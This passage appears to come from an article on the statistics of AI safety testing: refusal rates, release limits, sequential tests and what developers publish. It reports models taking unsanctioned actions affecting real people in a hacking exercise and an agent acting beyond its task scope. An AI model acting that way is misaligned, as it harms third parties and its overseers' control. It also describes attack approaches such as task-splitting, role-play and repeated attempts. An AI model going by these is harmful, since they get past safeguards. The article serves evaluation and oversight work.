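If some users repeat a request until it works, $D$ should count each series of attempts once, and the limit then applies to the ASR for that many attempts.

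By the rule of three, testing against the weapons limit takes about 3,000 requests with no failures, and few developers could write that many distinct ones. A second safeguard can relax the limit on the model. If a filter stops 90% of the model's harmful answers, the model's own limit rises to 1%, which 299 requests without a failure would support. But the filter has to stop 90% of the harmful answers the model gives under attack, and a disguise that gets a request past the model may well get the answer past the filter too.

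The value of $h$ is a guess, and if it could be ten times higher, the limit could be ten times lower. It is still worth stating, because every release implies some tolerance for failure, and outsiders can dispute a stated guess more easily than an unstated one. Writing about Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher risk threshold, but he wanted to know what result would have crossed it and called such assessments "a function of vibes". Those tests measure dangerous abilities, but readers of a refusal rate reported without a pass mark also can't tell what result would have counted as a failure.

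### Choosing which mistake to limit

A release test can pass an unsafe version or hold back a safe one. Suppose the developer applies the 10% limit to all 400 plain requests and releases the new version only if its failure rate is significantly below the limit at the 5% level. The earlier test that allowed for judge errors used the same rule. Here it allows at most 29 failures. The new version had 28, with a one-sided upper bound of 9.5% on its failure rate, so it narrowly passes this test too.

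The rule treats the two mistakes very differently:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 8.5% | 21% |
| 7% | 63% |
| 5% | 98% |

The test would hold back a version with a true rate of 7% more than a third of the time, even though that rate is within the limit. Testing with more requests would reduce this risk without raising the risk of passing an unsafe version.

The developer could reverse the rule and release the version unless the data show that its rate is *above* 10%. That would reward small tests. A version could fail four of 20 requests and still be released, because four failures in 20 are not significantly more than 10%. Under the original rule, a small test makes passing harder, so the developer has a reason to collect enough data.

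Holding back a safe version has costs too. In the example, users would keep the old version, which complied with more harmful requests. If $C_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the cost of releasing an unsafe version and $C_{\text{delay}}$ is the cost of delaying a safe one, release has the lower expected cost when

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) < \frac{C_{\text{delay}}}{C_{\text{delay}}+C_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

With a uniform prior, the probability that the new version's true rate is above 10% is about 2%. If an unsafe release is 20 times as bad as a delay, the cut-off for this probability is 4.8%, so the developer should release. If it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%, so the developer should test more. The usual 5% significance level is a convention, and a developer should use a stricter level for more serious harms.

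Developers also have options between release and delay. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Refusal tests alone cannot settle a release decision, because a model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still act outside the scope of its tasks. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its next Astra model, an agent that had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

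### Averages that hide a failing category

The version passes on average but could still clearly fail on one category of harm. The 400 requests cover ten categories, with 40 in each. If 12 of the 28 failures are fraud requests, the failure rate for fraud is 30%, with a Wilson interval of 18% to 45%, while the other nine categories have a combined rate of 4.4%.

The developer should therefore require every category to meet its own limit. Like the joint claim about safety and over-refusal, this needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but it needs more requests. With 40 requests in a category, the developer can show that the rate is below 10% only if there are no failures. A version with a true rate of 3% in every category would have a 30% chance of passing each one and about one chance in 200,000 of passing all ten. With 200 requests per category, a version could have up to 12 failures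 in each and still pass, and the same 3% version would pass all ten about 92% of the time.

The differences between tests of a real model can be just as large. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 passed on about 95% of single harmful prompts, but Anthropic judged its behaviour appropriate throughout in 84% of longer conversations about child safety and 60% of those about suicide and self-harm. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's chat site, the conversation figures rose to 100% and 94%. Anthropic warns against comparing scores between risk areas because each area has its own grading rules. Averaging the scores across areas would mean little for the same reason.

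Some averages also combine safety with helpfulness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. The index prevents a model that refuses everything from coming first, but it allows a gain on one measure to offset a loss on the other. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92, and so would a model that refused 90% and answered 96%. A customer choosing between products might reasonably accept that trade-off, but a developer with a 5% limit on harmful compliance could release only the first model.

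### Looking at the results more than once

A developer who checks the results during a test and stops when they look good is more likely to find a difference where none exists. Suppose two versions are equally safe and the developer calculates a p-value from all the results so far after each of five equal batches. Each p-value has a 5% chance of falling below 0.05, but the chance that at least one does is about 14%. With ten batches it is 19%, and with no limit on the number of checks it approaches 100%. Stopping as soon as an ordinary 95% confidence interval excludes zero also lowers the interval's coverage below 95%.

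The simplest solution is to fix the number of requests in advance and not look at the results until the end. A group sequential plan allows a set number of checks but requires stricter thresholds. With five checks, Pocock's version uses a threshold of about 0.016 at each. The O'Brien-Fleming version requires extremely strong evidence at the first check but has a threshold of about 0.041 at the last, so a test that runs to the end loses little statistical power.

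Anytime-valid methods let the developer check after every response and stop whenever it likes. To test the 10% limit, the developer starts with a running value of 1. After each refusal it multiplies the value by $0.95/0.90$, and after each failure by $0.05/0.10$. These are the ratios of how probable each result is at a failure rate of 5% and at 10%. The developer approves the version if the value ever reaches 20:

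| Requests so far | Failures so far | Running value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 1 | 12.1 |
| 70 | 1 | 20.9 |

This works because an unsafe version's running value doesn't grow on average. At a true rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is $0.9\times 1.056+0.1\times 0.5 = 1$, and at any higher rate it is below 1. The running value is like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin in a fair or losing game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a gambler *ever* has 20 coins is at most one in 20. So an unsafe version has at most a 5% chance of approval, no matter when the developer stops.

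Being able to stop early makes the test harder to pass. A version with no failures needs 56 requests to pass, compared with 29 in a test of fixed size. The developer's 28 failures in 400 would give a final value of only 2, so a version that narrowly passed the fixed test wouldn't pass this one. But a much safer version, with a true failure rate of 2%, would pass early, after about 80 requests on average.

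The developer has to choose the multipliers before the test and send the requests in random order. If the easiest categories came first, the value could reach 20 before the hard ones were sent. The guarantee also covers only one version of the model, so a developer who changes the model has to restart the value at 1. Even then, testing many candidates raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. A final test of only the chosen candidate, on fresh requests, avoids this.

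### What developers and government testers publish

Even within one document, the level of detail differs from test to test. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports these, among others:

| Test | Size | Attack budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful prompts | No prompt count | One prompt each | 94.67% harmless (± 0.73 points) |
| Influence operations | 160 conversations from 16 scenarios | A simulated user over several turns | Rates in a chart |
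| Automated attacker on hacking tasks | Eight runs per model | 400 calls to the model | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Over 6,500 requests | About 74 hours | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, in chat | 200 queries, half harmful and half dual-use | No number of attempts | Useful answers to two dual-use queries |

In the Gray Swan result, the attacker had no successes on 100 harmful queries, which puts the upper bound on this attacker's success rate at 3% for similar queries.

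The margins in the first row are harder to use. In the same card, the harmless rate for child-safety prompts is 99.90% ± 0.15 points, an interval that extends past 100%, and rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no margin. Wald intervals have both faults. A reader would need the number of prompts to replace them with Wilson intervals. If the margins are 95% intervals for independent responses, the one for Fable 5.1 corresponds to about 3,600 responses, while the ± 0.16 points for Claude Opus 5 corresponds to about 53,000. The table doesn't show whether the newer model was tested on fewer prompts or Anthropic handled repeated prompts differently. The accompanying text also omits the grader's error rates. At a false positive rate of 2%, more than a third of Fable 5.1's apparent failures would be false alarms.

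A percentage with no count is even less informative. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An improvement that large is unlikely to be luck unless the tests were tiny. But 91.5% could mean 43 refusals in 47, with an interval of 80% to 97%, or 4,300 in 4,700, with an interval of 91% to 92%. Similarly, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure is about one technique, and someone who tried many variations of it might still get through.

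Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute hacking exercise. The 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 35%. The exercise tested the model's conduct as an agent with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so the interval applies to repeated runs under those conditions, not to ordinary use.

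Readers should also avoid comparing results in a new card with those in an old one. OpenAI cautions in its GPT-5.6 card that figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those it published before. Anthropic attributes changes in its older models' results to routine updates of the tests. A comparison within a single card is fair as long as the developer reran the older model on the current test.

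Developers increasingly state such limits. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The note is about alignment tests, but the warning applies equally to refusal tests.

### What official texts ask for

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't specify a sample size, confidence level or acceptable failure rate.

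The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. They commit to rigorous evaluations with internal validity (the result is correct for the test itself), external validity (it carries over to the model's real use) and reproducibility (another team can obtain it again). They also commit to defining measurable risk tiers in advance and leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. This comes close to requiring a limit like $L$ and an upper bound below it, but the company still chooses the numbers. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the Code.

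In the United States, the main text is NIST AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft for public comment in January 2026. It is voluntary advice on automated benchmarks, so it has less to say about human red teams. It encourages evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share the details of their method and limit their claims to what the test can support. (The statistical models described earlier come from a separate report, NIST AI 800-3.)

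A company could therefore follow all three texts and still publish a percentage without a count. Under the Code, the EU's AI Office receives a full report on each model, while the public may get only a summary. Regulators may learn what they need that way, but customers and outside researchers may not.

### A results table for the example

The developer's findings fit in one table. Intervals are at the 95% level.

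| Entry | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, old version | 40 of 400; 10% (7.4% to 13.3%) | One response each, as flagged by the judge |
| Plain requests, new version | 28 of 400; 7% (4.9% to 9.9%) | The same requests, settings and judge |
| Change | −3 points (−5.4 to −0.6); p = 0.023 | Paired by request: 18 fixed, 6 newly failing |
| Judge | Caught 45 of 50 harmful responses; flagged 4 of 200 harmless ones | Lets readers make their own correction |
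| New version, corrected for the judge | 5.7% (1.9% to 9.6%) | Includes uncertainty about the judge |
| Worst category | Fraud: 12 of 40; 30% (18% to 45%) | Above the 10% limit |
| Harmless requests refused | 24 of 400 before, 30 of 400 now | Doesn't rule out a rise of more than 2 points |
| Average over 20 attack variants | 15% (13% to 17%) | 8,000 responses, clustered by request |
| Best single variant | 33% (27% to 40%) | Chosen on 200 requests, measured on the other 200 |
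| At least one variant works | 201 of 400; 50% (45% to 55%) | 20 attempts per request; a person checked the successes |
| After 100 attempts | 240 of 400; 60% (55% to 65%) | For users who keep trying |
| Next success uses a new strategy | 3% (0.7% to 5.3%) | For similar testers; says little about attackers who adapt |
| Decision | Hold | Fraud exceeds its limit; retest on fresh fraud requests after a fix |

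The developer should present the table with the plan written before the run, including the limit for each category and any planned checks during the run. The developer should also report departures from the plan, such as removing a broken attack variant.

With only the first three rows, the developer could have truthfully announced a statistically significant improvement in safety, even though the version would still have failed the release test.

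### How much to disclose

Full disclosure would mean publishing every request, attack and response. Outsiders could then repeat the analysis and find mistakes in the test, as Chouldechova and colleagues did when they read a public set of supposedly harmful requests. But anyone could use a published attack that still works, and a published test can end up in the training data of the next model, which would then score higher even if it were no safer.

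These risks come mainly from the text of the attacks and responses. Prompt counts, intervals, judge error rates and attack budgets barely help an attacker, so security is a poor reason to omit them. Results for each attack family could help more, because an attacker who learned that role-play works seven times as often as ciphers would know where to start. The developer can give these results to auditors at once and publish them after fixing the weakness.

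Keeping the test set private protects it from deliberate training, but outsiders then can't check whether its requests are harmful. Privacy is also incomplete, because a tester normally has to send the prompts to the developer's servers. The Artificial Analysis index combines four public evaluations with a private adversarial one of its own, and a large gap between a model's public and private results would be one sign of training on the public tests. The gap could also mean that the adversarial test is harder, and comparing it across several models would help distinguish the two explanations.

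Outside auditors can test configurations of a model that the public can't use. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) assesses biological risks in several configurations of OpenAI's model. With the full production safeguards, the model refused every request in a test about evading screening. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused. An auditor who tested only the finished product would have missed this weakness in one of its two layers of protection. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. That is good evidence of a repair, but because the same test had revealed the weakness, new requests would show more reliably how far the repair extends.

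SecureBio completed the assessment in less than three weeks. It received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Auditors depend on developers for access and often for payment.

Developers may also make the final decision on what counts as a failure. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted security work and that in the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, with help from a weaker model. The number of breaks was therefore 11, four or zero, depending on the success criterion. Anthropic described the cases in enough detail for readers to see why these counts differ, which they could not have learned from the ASR alone.

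A developer can also prove that it didn't change a private test after seeing the results. Before the run, it publishes a cryptographic hash of a file containing the requests and the analysis plan. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a small edit produces a different one. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches, without the developer making the requests public.
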